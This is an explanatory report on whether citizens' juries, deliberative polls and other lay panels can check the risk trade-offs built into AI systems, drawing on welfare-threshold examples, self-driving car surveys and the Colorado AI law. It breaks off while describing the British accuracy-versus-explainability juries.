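# Can Citizens Check the Moral Decisions of AI Systems? Lay Panels Compared with Experts and Regulators

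## What is a risk-based moral choice, and who could review one?

A risk-based moral choice is a decision that sets how much risk of harm each person bears, before anyone knows who will be harmed. Officials have long made such choices, for example when they set speed limits. Public bodies and companies now also build them into AI systems that select welfare applications for investigation, steer cars past cyclists or help to allocate donated kidneys. Engineers and officials usually decide how such a system trades one person's risk against another's, and several governments and research institutes have begun to ask whether ordinary people could check those decisions.

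### A threshold in a welfare office

In this invented example, a city receives 10,000 applications for a benefit, and 300 of them contain serious errors, a base rate of 3%. A computer model scores each application for how likely it is to contain an error, and an official chooses the threshold, the score above which the city investigates. A low threshold flags 1,000 applicants, 200 of them correctly, while a high threshold flags 400, 120 of them correctly. The applicants flagged wrongly (800 with the low threshold, 280 with the high one) are false positives. The faulty applications the system misses (100 with the low threshold, 180 with the high one) are false negatives.

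If the official lowers the threshold, the city catches 80 more errors and wrongly investigates 520 more people, or 6.5 for each extra error. Whether to accept that rate is a moral question. Count a wrongful investigation as 1 unit of harm and a missed error as β units. The total harm is then 800 + 100β at the low threshold and 280 + 180β at the high one, and the two are equal when β is 6.5. Anyone who thinks a missed error is as bad as ten wrongful investigations should choose the low threshold, and anyone who puts the figure at four should choose the high one. A better model would reduce the harm at both thresholds, but it would not determine β. Choosing either threshold implies a judgment about whether β is above or below 6.5, even if the official has never considered it.

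*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) does the same calculation explicitly for kidneys from deceased donors, where the choice is between keeping an organ in the normal allocation sequence and routing it outside that sequence. If p is the probability that a kidney belongs in the sequence, keeping it there has an expected loss of 1 − p, and routing it outside has an expected loss of βp. The two are equal at p = 1/(1 + β), so a kidney stays in the sequence when p is above that threshold. The paper sets seven values of β in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which lower the threshold from about 0.91 to 0.10. It then reports results for β = 0.5, a threshold of two thirds. With a different β, the same model and data would route some of the kidneys differently.

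The philosopher Robert Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that any procedure that acts on predictions exposes people to the risk of a wrong decision, and that a fair procedure gives proper weight to the interests of everyone it exposes. In his view, this weighing happens when the threshold is chosen.

### Expected harm and three ways to share it

The welfare example has only two kinds of mistake, and it treats every wrongful investigation as equally bad. Most cases involve more kinds of mistake, and some are worse than others, so analysts need a common unit to compare them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) distinguishes five common uses of the word "risk". The standard technical one is expected harm, which is the probability of a bad event multiplied by its severity. For example, a 10% chance of losing €200 and a 1% chance of losing €2,000 both have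 an expected loss of €20.

Calculating the risk of a driving decision takes many inputs. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that generates many possible paths for a car. For each path and each road user, it multiplies the probability of a collision by the harm the collision would do. It estimates harm on a scale from 0 to 1, based on factors such as speed, mass and angle of impact, with separate formulas for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The researchers deliberately left out age and gender. They also set a maximum acceptable risk. If overtaking a group of cyclists would exceed it, the car stays behind them unless it has no safer option.

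This is quite different from the trolley problem, the thought experiment in which a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021), an earlier paper by the same group, lists how the trolley problem differs from real traffic. Its deaths are certain, it allows two options where a car has a continuous range of paths, and it often leaves out how the danger arose. *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles* (Krügel and Uhl, 2024), which surveyed Germans on where a self-driving car should position itself between other vehicles, adds that every ordinary manoeuvre redistributes risk. For example, a car that moves away from a lorry on its left moves closer to whoever is on its right.

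Once each person has a figure for expected harm, there are at least three rules for choosing between options:

- **Smallest total.** Add up everyone's expected harm and take the option with the lowest sum. The driving literature calls this the Bayes principle.
- **Smallest burden on the worst-placed person.** Find the largest individual share in each option and take the option where that share is lowest. Philosophers call this kind of rule maximin.
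- **Equal shares.** Take the option with the smallest differences between people.

Suppose one option gives two people risks of 4 and 1 units, and another gives them 3 each. The first has the smaller total (5 against 6), while the second has the smaller maximum (3 against 4) and divides the risk equally. Choosing the second means accepting one extra unit of expected harm overall so that nobody carries 4. The smallest-maximum and equal-shares rules agree here, but they can conflict. If the first option's risks were 2 and 1 instead, both people would be safer with it, and only someone who strictly followed the equal-shares rule would refuse it.

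The encyclopedia gives a starker example, in which someone must expose either one person to a 0.9 probability of death or each of a hundred people to a 0.01 probability. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the smallest-total rule requires exposing the one person. Many people recoil from that choice, and the rule for the worst-placed person requires exposing the hundred instead.

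Philosophers have not settled how to make moral choices that involve risk. John Harsanyi and John Rawls both imagined people choosing the rules of a society before they know their own place in it. Harsanyi had them assume an equal chance of being anyone in that society, and concluded that they would maximise expected welfare. Rawls gave them no probabilities, and concluded that they would protect the worst position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both thought experiments are unlikely to help much with actual risks, because the people who face those risks already know a good deal about who they are.

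Engineers tend to combine the rules. Geisslinger and colleagues take a weighted sum of all three, then give less weight to risks to people who caused the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses the same three components and notes that designers can add weight for vulnerable road users. Someone has to choose these weights, which serve the same purpose as β in the welfare office. In both papers, "maximin" means minimising the worst possible harm whatever its probability, so a remote chance of a death can count for more than a likely broken leg. A reviewer who approved "maximin" in the sense of the smallest expected burden would have approved a different rule.

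A risk calculation also depends on whose risk it counts. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) observes that motion planners have commonly treated risk as potential harm to the automated vehicle itself, and proposes a planner that can switch between the perspectives of all road users. Multiplying probability by severity also leaves out consent, intention and the distribution of benefits, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests belong in the moral assessment of a risk. For example, two people may face the same expected harm even though one volunteered for it and the other gets nothing in return.

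### Who might sit in judgement

A lay panel, meaning any group of non-specialists who judge an AI system or its decisions, could review such choices. Governments have long experience with panels on other subjects. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, tracked 716 deliberative processes in 28 of its member countries between 1979 and 2023.

A citizens' jury is a small deliberative panel in which roughly 12 to 25 people hear witnesses for several days and then vote or report. According to Česnulaitytė's chapter in an OECD report, *Models of representative deliberative processes*, Ned Crosby developed the method in the United States in 1971. His juries had 12 to 24 members and usually sat for three to six days in a row. Organisers in Canada and Australia later ran larger juries over several weekends, and the average in the OECD's data is 34 people and 4.1 days.

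Many organisers recruit by a method called a civic lottery. They post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations at random, then select a panel from those who accept so that it matches the public on traits such as age, gender, place and income. Juries on AI have sometimes used cheaper methods. *A citizen jury for socially acceptable AI systems*, by Rogliano and Pop Stefanija, describes a Brussels jury of 20 residents whom an algorithm selected from just over a hundred people who had responded to online and street campaigns. The organisers of two British juries of 18 people each advertised on the radio, in newspapers and in job listings, according to Participedia's *Citizens Juries on Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a catalogue entry flagged for missing citations.

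The difference matters because people who answer advertisements are not a random sample of the public. In another chapter of the OECD report, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė note that open invitations disproportionately attract people who are older, male, well educated, affluent, white and urban. A careful draw can correct for age and schooling, but it can correct for an unusual interest in technology only if the organisers measure that too. Posted invitations reach people who would never have looked for the advertisement, though they do not remove the problem entirely, since most recipients are free to throw the letter away.

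A citizens' assembly uses the same kind of lottery on a larger scale. The six assemblies in the OECD's data averaged 90 members and 18.8 days of meetings, spread over most of a year. British Columbia held the first in 2004, on electoral reform. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* describes a larger but shorter European Union panel, in which about 150 randomly selected people met for three sessions in three months to discuss topics that included AI.

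In a deliberative poll, which James Fishkin devised in 1988, a random sample answers a survey, receives a briefing, questions experts, talks in small groups and answers the survey again. On average, 226 people take part for 1.6 days. The poll measures how opinions changed but does not produce detailed recommendations. Ideally, organisers also survey a control group that has had no briefing or discussion, because otherwise they cannot tell whether the event caused the change.

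A council of affected people is a standing body whose members are drawn from the people a system judges and their advocates. Amsterdam consulted one about an algorithm for selecting welfare applications to investigate. The closest OECD term is the "closed call", in which officials choose people for their experience, affiliation or role in a community. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė criticize closed calls because the people with the most to lose tend to dominate them. In a council of affected people this is intended, but it means the council cannot claim to represent the public as a whole.

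Lay people can also sit on a committee of specialists. The institution normally appoints them, often after they apply. The specialists can explain the technical papers to lay members but also outnumber them.

Expert review is assessment by people with technical, legal or ethical training, including audits and the work of ethics committees. Tennison (2026), who chairs the UK government's Responsible AI Advisory Panel, writes in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel* that the panel advises ministers and individual AI projects, and draws on industry, academia, civil society and the public sector.

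Regulatory review is assessment by or for a public authority that has legal power to demand evidence, order changes or impose penalties. One example is the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which oversees data protection and helped commission the two British juries.

### Four things to review

In the invented welfare office, a panel could examine the system's rule, individual decisions, the pattern of outcomes, or the city's conduct. Each requires different evidence, so "review the algorithm" is too vague an instruction for any of these bodies.

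The rule is the threshold and whatever weights lie behind it. A panel can review it before the system processes any applications, and the evidence is short: 6.5 more wrongful investigations for each extra error. The Brussels jury worked at the level of rules. Over three Saturdays, 24 hours in all, it considered how an AI system should share out electricity among households during a shortage. It produced seven guiding principles, including that the system should be fair and meet everyone's primary needs, and that it should exclude discriminatory data. Pop Stefanija, who ran the jury, concedes that coding the results into an algorithm would be a real challenge. One difficulty is that many values of β are compatible with a principle of fairness.

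A single decision is easier to picture, but when it involves risk, its outcome is a poor guide to whether it was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a bridge with a 50% chance of collapsing under a heavy load. Someone sends the load across without reinforcing the bridge, and it holds. Few people would say that this luck made the decision a good one. Conversely, a wrongful investigation by the welfare office does not by itself prove a malfunction, because a city that chose the low threshold accepted about 800 of them. By opening an applicant's file, a panel could still check whether the system used the right facts or had, for example, recorded somebody else's income.

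A panel needs counts to judge the pattern of outcomes, and it also has to decide which counts matter. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a tool that scores American defendants on their likelihood of rearrest. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who were not rearrested, 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants had been labelled high-risk. It called the tool biased. The makers replied that a given score meant roughly the same chance of rearrest for either group. Both claims were true. The base rates of rearrest differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Long explains that when a tool's scores mean the same thing for two groups with different base rates, a single threshold will produce a higher false positive rate (the share of people not rearrested who were labelled high-risk) in the group with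 the higher base rate. He concludes that equal false positive rates do not measure fairness at all, a much stronger claim than most of the field would make. A panel that sees only ProPublica's percentages, or only the makers' reply, will probably think the question is settled.

The conduct of the institution covers who chose the threshold, what officials do to people the system flags, and how anyone can contest it. Rogliano and Pop Stefanija discuss the Dutch child benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused many people of fraud with the help of a system that incorporated racial profiling. The software produced the suspicion, but public bodies made the accusations and removed children from some families. Institutional conduct also affects which threshold is acceptable. If an investigation means one letter asking for a payslip, 520 more wrongful investigations may be acceptable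 to catch 80 more errors. If it means four months without payments, the same threshold does far more harm.

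## Are ordinary people's judgements about risk steady enough to check a machine by?

The cheapest way to find out whether the public would accept a machine's rule is to survey people who have had no briefing or discussion. Their answers are steady enough to serve as a check only if they change when something relevant changes, such as the chance of a crash or the number of people it would kill, and stay the same when a researcher just rewords the question. Much of the research on this is about self-driving cars.

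### Why certain deaths are a poor model of risk

The best-known survey is the Moral Machine, a website where Edmond Awad and colleagues gathered about 40 million decisions for a study published in 2018. Each visitor saw 13 dilemmas in which a self-driving car was bound to kill somebody, and chose who would die. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

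Anyone could take part in the study, and men in their twenties and thirties were overrepresented. Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021), in *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, think this matters less than it seems. About 490,000 participants also completed a demographic survey, and none of the traits it covered (age, gender, education, income, politics or religion) reversed any of the study's nine preferences. This addresses the excess of young men, but not the possibility that participants were unusually interested in the subject, which is also a weakness of juries recruited by advertisement.

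The certainty of the deaths is a bigger problem. Tolmeijer, Arpatzoglou and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception* that Awad and colleagues conceded it was technologically unrealistic. Certainty also removes the choice that a real car has to make between a likelier crash and a worse one. Krügel and Uhl compare a one-half chance that one person dies with a one-third chance that two people die. A car that avoids collisions would take the one-third chance, but a car that minimised expected deaths would take the one-half chance, because it gives 0.5 expected deaths rather than 0.67. Nobody can tell from the Moral Machine which of these cars people want.

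In *Autonomous vehicles and moral judgments under risk*, Krügel and Uhl (2022) tested how people judge the trolley problem when the five people in the tram's path might escape. They recruited 1,011 people in the United States for three online studies and showed each person a single case. In the ordinary trolley problem, 92% would divert the tram from the five people to the one. When the five had a 1% chance of escaping, 91% would still divert it. Support fell gradually as that chance rose to 20%, 50% and 80%, down to 49% when the chance was 80%.

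The 49% is roughly what we would expect if participants compared only expected deaths. If the five die with a probability of 0.2, the expected number of deaths is 1, the same as on the other track, so someone who counts only expected deaths has no reason to prefer either. But support for diverting the tram had already fallen when the five had a 50% chance of escape. Staying on course then meant 2.5 expected deaths against 1, so the same person would have diverted the tram as readily as before. Some participants seem to have been more reluctant to impose a certain death than the expected deaths alone would justify.

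The last of the three studies replaced the tram with an empty self-driving car and divided every probability by a hundred. The car had to pass between five road workers and a single worker. The chance of hitting the single worker was always 1%, while the chance of hitting the five was 1%, 0.8%, 0.5% or 0.2%. The answers were virtually identical to those about the tram. This is good evidence of steadiness, because the ratios between the risks had not changed. It also counts against the suspicion, common among critics of the trolley problem, that people judge small risks completely differently from certain deaths. But each person saw only one case, so the study shows steadiness only in the group's average. An individual might still have answered inconsistently if shown two cases.

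### Where should the car drive?

Krügel and Uhl's 2024 survey of 1,807 people in Germany replaced the two tracks with a slider. Each participant saw a picture of a yellow self-driving car between two other road users and could drag the car to any of 99 positions. Red bars under the neighbouring vehicles showed the chance of hitting each one. The total chance of a collision was lowest in the middle and rose exponentially as the car approached either side. Participants knew that any collision would kill everyone involved. The researchers varied how many people sat in the neighbouring cars, whether a cyclist replaced one of those cars, and whether the yellow car was empty or carried the participant.

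Participants put the car almost exactly in the middle when there was one person on each side, and moved it towards the vehicle with fewer people when the numbers differed. A machine that only avoided collisions, or one that gave each neighbour an equal share of the risk, would have stayed in the middle in both cases. On average, the German participants moved partway towards the rule of minimising total risk, accepting a somewhat higher chance of a crash and a higher risk for the person travelling alone to protect the larger group.

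Participants did the same when they imagined themselves inside the yellow car, where leaving the middle raised their own chance of dying. This surprised Krügel and Uhl, who invited a random subsample back to check whether people had misread the picture. When they asked 51 people to put the car where a passenger would be safest, the average position was 49.5, almost exactly the middle. They showed another 57 people two pictures, and 50 chose the safer one. At the end, 99 of the 108 correctly answered a question in words about where the risk was lowest. Misunderstanding therefore explains little of the result. However, the original survey had excluded anyone who failed two control questions, so its sample matched the German population on age, gender and region only among people who could follow the instructions.

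The cyclist received slightly more room than a car with one occupant, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.088). The cyclist's greater vulnerability could not explain it, because every collision was fatal for everybody. Krügel and Uhl suggest that a cyclist might deserve a bonus for imposing less risk on others.

In the scenes with an empty yellow car, each additional passenger on the fuller side moved the slider by only about two points out of 99. Individual answers varied far more, and the fit of the paper's regression implies a standard deviation of nearly 19 points around the trend. Some of that spread is clumsiness, since even the 51 people who were looking for the safest position had a standard deviation of about 12. If 18 people, the size of the two British juries, each set the slider once, their average would typically miss the population's by more than four points, or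 about the effect of two passengers. A survey of 1,800 people can establish which way the public wants the car to lean, but a small panel that voted without discussion could not reliably establish how far.

Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, extended the research to almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries. They found very similar preferences, and in every country the vast majority departed from the principle of minimising the probability of an accident. The Moral Machine had found larger regional differences, such as a weaker preference for the young in its mainly Asian cluster. However, its visitors had to choose between kinds of people, and cultures may disagree less about how to share a small risk. If the agreement holds up, a reviewer would have grounds for questioning a car that ignored how many people a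 crash could kill, whatever country it drove in.

### Risk to oneself, and what people would buy

It is easy to be generous when moving a slider, but *Risk of Injury in Moral Dilemmas With Autonomous Vehicles* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2021) made the sacrifice more explicit. In its scenarios, American participants programmed a car that would meet five pedestrians in a tunnel. The car could swerve into the wall, endangering the participant as its driver, or carry on towards the pedestrians. Risk meant the chance of serious injury, including death.

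In the first experiment, with 94 people, the driver and each pedestrian always faced the same risk, which ranged from 10% to 90%. The pedestrians' combined risk was always five times the driver's, so someone who followed the smallest-total rule would choose the wall every time. Participants became less willing to choose the wall as the risk rose. This departs from the rule but isn't necessarily a mistake, because a person who understands both risks may accept a 10% chance of injury to protect strangers and refuse a 90% chance.

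The researchers then varied the two risks separately with 276 new participants. People chose the wall more often when the pedestrians' risk was higher and less often when their own was, as one would hope. Another 111 people set a switching point, the risk to pedestrians above which the car should hit the wall. The average switching point rose with the driver's risk but always stayed below it, so on average people would accept a larger risk to the driver than each pedestrian faced, presumably because there were five pedestrians. But this average combines people who were weighing risks with people who had a fixed rule, because de Melo and colleagues scored anyone who always chose the wall as 0 and anyone who always chose the pedestrians as 100.

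People don't always want to buy what they approve of. In surveys by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, which Savulescu and colleagues summarise, 76% of participants preferred cars that would save the most lives in a crash. But when participants rated from 1 to 100 how likely they were to buy a car, one that protected them and their families scored 50 and one that might sacrifice them scored 19.

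A person could consistently approve of a rule for self-driving cars and still be unwilling to buy a car that follows it. De Melo and colleagues illustrate this with four car owners. Each owner gets 16 points if all four program their cars to spare pedestrians, and 8 if all four protect the driver. An owner who spares pedestrians while the other three protect themselves gets only 4. Each owner therefore has good reason to want everyone to spare pedestrians, and equally good reason not to do so alone. A reviewer of a public rule is deciding for everyone, so approval is more relevant than willingness to buy. This explanation is incomplete, though, because survey participants also said they would be less likely to buy a self-driving car if the government required all such cars to save the most lives.

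Krügel and Uhl suggest that this dilemma may be milder in ordinary traffic, since their participants took on extra risk for others. But their survey asked where the car should drive, not which car people would pay for, so it does not show that people would buy a car that drives this way. They recommend repeating the study with participants who lose money whenever "their" car crashes. The added risk need not be large. In the simulations of *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, a planner that took account of everyone's risk raised the risk cost to its own vehicle by 7.45% to 8.71% and significantly lowered the risk cost to other road users.

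### What else moves the answers

Tolmeijer and colleagues changed features of the survey that designers often treat as incidental. They showed 406 people eight crash dilemmas each, from the viewpoint of a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer, and gave about half of them only 15 seconds to answer. They also let people say they had no preference, which the Moral Machine did not.

The viewpoint made no significant difference. Time pressure had a real but small effect, raising the share of cases in which people chose to swerve and spare the pedestrians from 61% with unlimited time to about 64%. The option to express no preference mattered more, and participants chose it in 18.9% of cases. A survey that forces a choice will count those answers as support for one rule or the other.

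The largest shifts were on a different question, how willing people were to use a self-driving car at all. On a scale from 0 to 1, average willingness was 0.56 after neutral descriptions, 0.43 after descriptions that emphasised crashes, and 0.69 after descriptions that compared the crashes with human drivers' records. The cars performed comparably in all of them. Everyone read the descriptions in the same order, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of framing and order, but neither should matter so much. When the public is asked whether a system is "acceptable", the answer is likely to depend heavily on the description people have just read. In the same survey, people's choices between swerving and continuing changed much less.

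People also take cues from one another. In their final experiment, de Melo and colleagues told some of their 200 participants that most people in earlier studies had chosen the wall when pedestrians faced a high risk, and told others that few had. Participants shifted towards the choice they were told was more common, though many still chose the wall after hearing that others had protected themselves. This is a reason to record each lay panel member's view before the members hear one another's.

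Other answers are harder to classify as errors. Tolmeijer and colleagues report that Björn Meder and colleagues found that people want a car to stay in its lane and brake by default, even when another manoeuvre would produce a better outcome. Savulescu and colleagues suggest that a preference for doing nothing may be a bias towards the status quo. They also note that a German government ethics commission reached a similar position by argument, concluding that a car should not change course to sacrifice someone who was not involved. A survey that records only people's answers cannot show whether they chose the default from inertia or on principle. The preference also depends on the options available. When Tolmeijer and colleagues made an emergency stop impossible in their scenes, most people chose to swerve.

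Something similar happens when people can leave a decision to chance. In *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas*, Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz (2021) had students earn money at a tedious task, then asked some of them to cancel either one person's earnings or two other people's, or to let a computer choose with equal odds. When the choice was hypothetical, 35% of 52 students left it to the computer. When real money was at stake, 46% of 50 did, almost as many as the 48% who cancelled one person's earnings. The samples are too small to show that real stakes made students more likely to leave the choice to chance, but many still did so when the money was real.

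Leaving the choice to the computer does worse by the smallest-total rule, because it cancels 1.5 people's earnings on average instead of 1. But it gives all three people the same 50% risk. When Bodenschatz and colleagues asked 72 other students to rate the morality of each choice, half gave their highest rating to the person who had left it to chance. They seem to have preferred chance because it was fair, not because it avoided responsibility. An analyst who counted only losses would have judged this preference irrational.

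### Are preference surveys useless for ethics?

The philosopher John Harris would reject a survey of preferences even if the order of the questions did not affect the answers and the sample was representative. According to Savulescu and colleagues, he calls the Moral Machine "useless" and considers it "outrageous in the extreme" to let individual preferences decide who is spared and who dies. The fact that people prefer an outcome cannot by itself justify what a car does to somebody else.

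The objection has some historical support. Savulescu and colleagues point out that majorities once believed in the subordination of women and the superiority of white people, and that some participants in smaller trolley studies have discriminated by race, class or disability. If the Moral Machine had asked visitors whether to spare their own ethnic group, many might well have said yes. Even if that preference were strong and stable, that would be no reason to build it into a car.

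But Harris's position still leaves someone else to choose the rule, and it is not obvious who. Savulescu and colleagues argue that moral theory cannot settle the choice alone, because the main theories conflict. In the trolley problem, a utilitarian would divert the tram, some philosophers who put duties before outcomes would refuse, and a strict egalitarian might toss a coin. Most theories also rely at some point on intuitions about cases, and in practice these intuitions come from a small and unusual group of philosophers. Savulescu and colleagues cite evidence that framing influences philosophers' intuitions too. This evidence weakens the case for excluding the public's intuitions as unreliable while still trusting the experts', though it does not make the public's intuitions any more reliable.

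They add a democratic argument. The public has to live with the rule, and public support for a policy is at least some reason to adopt it. This is a more modest claim than the one Harris attacks, because it doesn't treat public support as enough to justify a rule.

### Filtering preferences through ethical theory

The procedure that Savulescu and colleagues propose, collective reflective equilibrium in practice, tries to give public preferences some influence without giving them the last word. It adapts a method associated with Rawls, in which a person adjusts general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. In the collective version, the judgements about cases come from the public. It works roughly as follows:

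1. Researchers survey a large and representative part of the public about the cases in question.
2. They screen the answers. They check that people understood the question and had time to think, that changes in order or wording do not alter the result, and, where possible, that people act as they say they would.
3. Citizens' juries or assemblies, where feasible, discuss the results, clarify what people meant and identify the principles behind their views.
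4. Policymakers with ethical and technical advice compare the surviving preferences with the main ethical theories and existing guidelines. They discard a preference that all or most reasonable theories reject, however popular it is, and give more weight to one that several theories support.
5. The resulting policy goes through the normal democratic process.

Savulescu and colleagues try this on the Moral Machine. Its participants preferred to save women over men, but none of the three theories they consider (utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and contractualism) supports that preference, so they discard it. They keep the preference for saving more people, because utilitarians count lives and contractualists can use a simplified version of Rawls's thought experiment, in which someone who does not know their own place is more likely to belong to the larger group. Age is less clear. Both theories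 might favour a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but in another study people often preferred a coin toss when the difference in life expectancy was small, such as 40 years against 41.

The screening in this example is rather lenient. Savulescu and colleagues accept the Moral Machine's answers as probably robust, partly because written and pictorial versions gave the same results. Yet both versions forced a choice between certain deaths, and later experiments suggest that this conceals a good deal about people's preferences. As evidence that people prefer to save the greater number, Savulescu and colleagues cite a study in which only 2 of 109 people would toss a coin to decide between saving one life and saving five. In Bodenschatz and colleagues' experiment, nearly half of the students left the choice between one loss and two to chance. These results do not contradict each other, because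 the studies differed in both the stakes and the ratio, but the preference for saving more people may be weaker when the numbers are close.

Matching preferences to theories also requires choices that the public never sees. Kuilman, Andriamahery and colleagues (2023), in *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences*, converted the answers of 51,122 Moral Machine participants into support for six ethical principles, then had an imaginary parliament of 100 delegates vote on each dilemma. To apply one of these principles, saving the most years of life, the researchers assumed that children were 10, adults 35 and elderly people 60, and that everyone would live to 85. Saving a child therefore counted for 75 years, as much as saving three elderly people at 25 years each. With different assumed ages, the same principle could favour a different group. Kuilman and colleagues conclude that the results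 depend heavily on how one formulates the principles, and they advise caution.

Applied to the German slider survey, the procedure would probably endorse giving a full car more room than a car with one occupant. Utilitarians and contractualists could accept this, but a strict egalitarian would not. None of these theories determines the distance, just as none would determine β in the welfare office. Savulescu and colleagues admit that they have no ready method for cases where only some theories support a widespread intuition, though they suggest giving more weight to theories that better reflect the public's views.

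Savulescu and colleagues also want someone to collect and audit the decisions that self-driving cars actually make, since even experts may be unable to follow the computation behind each one. Auditors would judge whether the decisions make sense according to the best ethical theories. Savulescu and colleagues give the public a part in choosing the rule, but they do not mention a public role in checking whether the car follows it.

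## What changes when lay people deliberate about AI decisions?

The participants who diverted trams and positioned self-driving cars had no briefing and nobody to discuss the question with. Deliberative polls, citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies provide briefings and discussion, which often change people's opinions. *DeliberationBench* (2026), a paper on how language models influence their users' views, summarises findings from deliberative polls by Fishkin and other researchers. Participants learn a measurable amount, substantial shifts in average opinion are not uncommon, and people on opposite sides of a complex policy dispute can end up significantly closer. But a panel that checks AI systems also needs its new opinions to be better than its old ones.

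### A poll on a law that never took effect

In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held a deliberative poll on Colorado's 2024 law on decision-making algorithms. The law covered systems that help to decide who gets a job, a loan or health insurance, but not generative AI. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports that 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado took part. They discussed AI in workplaces, healthcare and housing; consumers' rights; and the legal duties of organisations that develop or use such systems. The lab compared the participants with control groups of 273 people nationally and 67 in Colorado.

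The size of these groups limits what the comparison can detect. If about half of each group supports a proposal, the difference between the two national groups has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and the difference between the two Colorado groups has one of about 18. Adjusting for each person's earlier answers narrows these margins, but the Colorado comparison could still miss a ten-point shift among the people the law was meant to protect.

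Colorado never put the law into effect. Legislators had postponed it to June 2026 after what Mondaq's *Colorado Repeals And Replaces Its AI Act* describes as immediate and sustained opposition from industry. KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026) reported that a working group appointed by the governor agreed on a different approach in March. In April, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the law's enforcement, and the federal government moved to join the case. The governor signed a narrower replacement on 14 May, due to start on 1 January 2027. That date still stood in November, when *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) set out what companies would have to do.

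According to the law firm Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), Colorado no longer requires companies to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, run a risk management programme or assess a system's impact every year. Companies must still tell people that they use an automated system and, within 30 days of an unfavourable decision, explain in plain language what part the system played. The person can then ask to correct wrong data and to have the decision reviewed by someone with the training and authority to overrule the system. Only the state's attorney general can enforce these duties, with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026). A federal court order has barred the attorney general from starting enforcement for a set period.

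The original law would have required companies to look for discrimination across a system's decisions, while the replacement mainly helps people contest individual decisions. An applicant who receives an explanation may notice that the system recorded the wrong income, but cannot tell from one file whether it rejects one group more often than another. The poll's participants therefore deliberated partly about duties that Colorado has since dropped, although their discussion of consumers' rights still applies to much of the new law.

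### Do people trust AI more once they have learned about it?

In a poll by the Norwegian research centre NORCE and Stanford, participants learned about three uses of AI: deciding where to settle refugees, running a welfare-to-work programme, and deciding on parole. Afterwards, they were more supportive of AI in these decisions overall, according to *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024). The poll had a control group, so this is experimental evidence, not just a correlation between knowledge and support. NORCE's project page, *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* ("Is the Norwegian public sector ready for the AI revolution?"), also mentions significant concerns, which varied with people's political party and social background. It lists the Research Council of Norway as the funder.

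Other polls have moved opinion in the same direction. *Deliberation and AI Optimism* (Arnesen, Tai and Serban) notes that deliberative polling can make people more optimistic about AI, but says it remains unclear how much the effect differs between demographic groups.

A control group can show that an event raised support, but not that the extra support was deserved. Participants may have lost an unfounded fear of parole algorithms, or they may have read a briefing that described the benefits more vividly than the faults. If support would have risen just as much for a badly designed algorithm, the rise is little evidence that this one is good. The researchers could test this by asking one group to assess a sound algorithm and another to assess a faulty one, with briefings of the same quality. If panels are a useful check, support should rise more for the sound algorithm.

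In November 2025 the Stanford lab held a larger poll on AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks for a user. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people from the United States and India took part online, and names Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft as partners. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. According to Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents*, participants also consistently prioritised knowing when they were dealing with an agent. Companies that build or use agents have a stake in these answers, although academics and civil society groups vetted the briefing materials.

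The forum's participants accepted riskier agents on the condition that users approve their actions. This safeguard is sensible when the user bears the risk, as when someone checks the amount before letting an agent pay a bill. In many risk-based moral choices, however, someone else bears the risk. When a welfare office uses AI to flag applicants for investigation, the official is the user, but the applicant bears the risk. Requiring the official to approve every investigation may catch some mistakes, but it doesn't give the applicant any control.

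### Accuracy or explanation?

The two British citizens' juries considered the narrower question of whether an AI system should explain its decisions even if that makes it less accurate. *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, 2021) describes the juries, which met in Manchester and Coventry in February 2019. Each had 18 members and lasted five days. The organisers advertised on a job website and, in Coventry, on a volunteering website. The Participedia entry on the juries also mentions radio and newspapers, but the researchers' account does not. The organisers chose 36 people from 451 applicants, roughly matching the population of England on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment.

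They also tried to match the jurors' existing views on automated decisions to those in a national survey, which reduces the risk of a jury made up of enthusiasts. Both juries had the same facilitators and heard the same presentations. Three outsiders checked the materials for bias, and the people who ran the juries did not analyse what the jurors said.

The jurors considered four scenarios: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and a criminal justice case that involved predicting whether someone would reoffend. In each scenario they could choose between three imaginary systems:

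- System A followed explicit rules. It was less accurate than a human expert, but people could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
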